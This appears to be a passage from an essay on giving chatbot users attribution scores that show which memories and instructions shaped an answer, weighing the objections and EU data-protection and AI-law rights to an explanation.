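The strongest objection may be that attribution scores, like raw reasoning, could reveal confidential instructions. Someone trying to get around a safety rule could also use the scores to find out which wording triggers it. A tool could reduce this risk by showing only a category, such as "company instruction about length". Even that would disclose more than companies do now. If a hidden instruction favoured a partner's products, the label would expose it, which the company might dislike but users would have good reason to want.

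Privacy is manageable in the display, since OpenAI already leaves memory sources out of shared links. It is harder to protect in the record of the context, which would hold copies of emails, health details and other people's messages. A company could store links to the original items instead, but then if the user deleted the "vegetarian" memory, the tool could no longer explain why the assistant suggested a curry last month. Deleting the record along with the memory still seems the better default, because people who delete something usually want it gone.

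Delay matters less if the tool runs only when someone asks. The ablated passes don't depend on each other, so a company can run them at the same time. Generating all the answers this way takes about as long as generating one ordinary answer. Replaying every later turn would take longer, because each reply depends on the one before.

Companies might also worry that precise scores would mislead people. A user who sees "vegetarian: 35%" could read it as the share of the answer that came from their diet, or as the chance that their diet mattered. Warren and colleagues' interviewees had the same kind of trouble with "85% confident". This is a good reason to show counts instead of percentages, but it hardly justifies showing nothing, since users can already misread citations and source lists.

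### What EU law gives a user

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For a chatbot user, that includes their chats and saved memories, and Dash and colleagues' study of ChatGPT memories relied on such requests. If a company recorded which memories entered each conversation, users could probably request that record too. But the GDPR doesn't appear to require a company to create such a record or to calculate how much each memory influenced an answer. A company may also be able to withhold its hidden instructions as trade secrets.

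The GDPR gives people a stronger right when a company makes a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used her data. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to reporting an ablation. The rule doesn't cover a dinner plan, which has no such effects, or most chatbot advice, because the user decides whether to follow it.

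The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems seriously affects them. The organisation that used the system, such as an employer that rejected a job applicant, has to explain the AI's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to show which sentence of the application led to the rejection.
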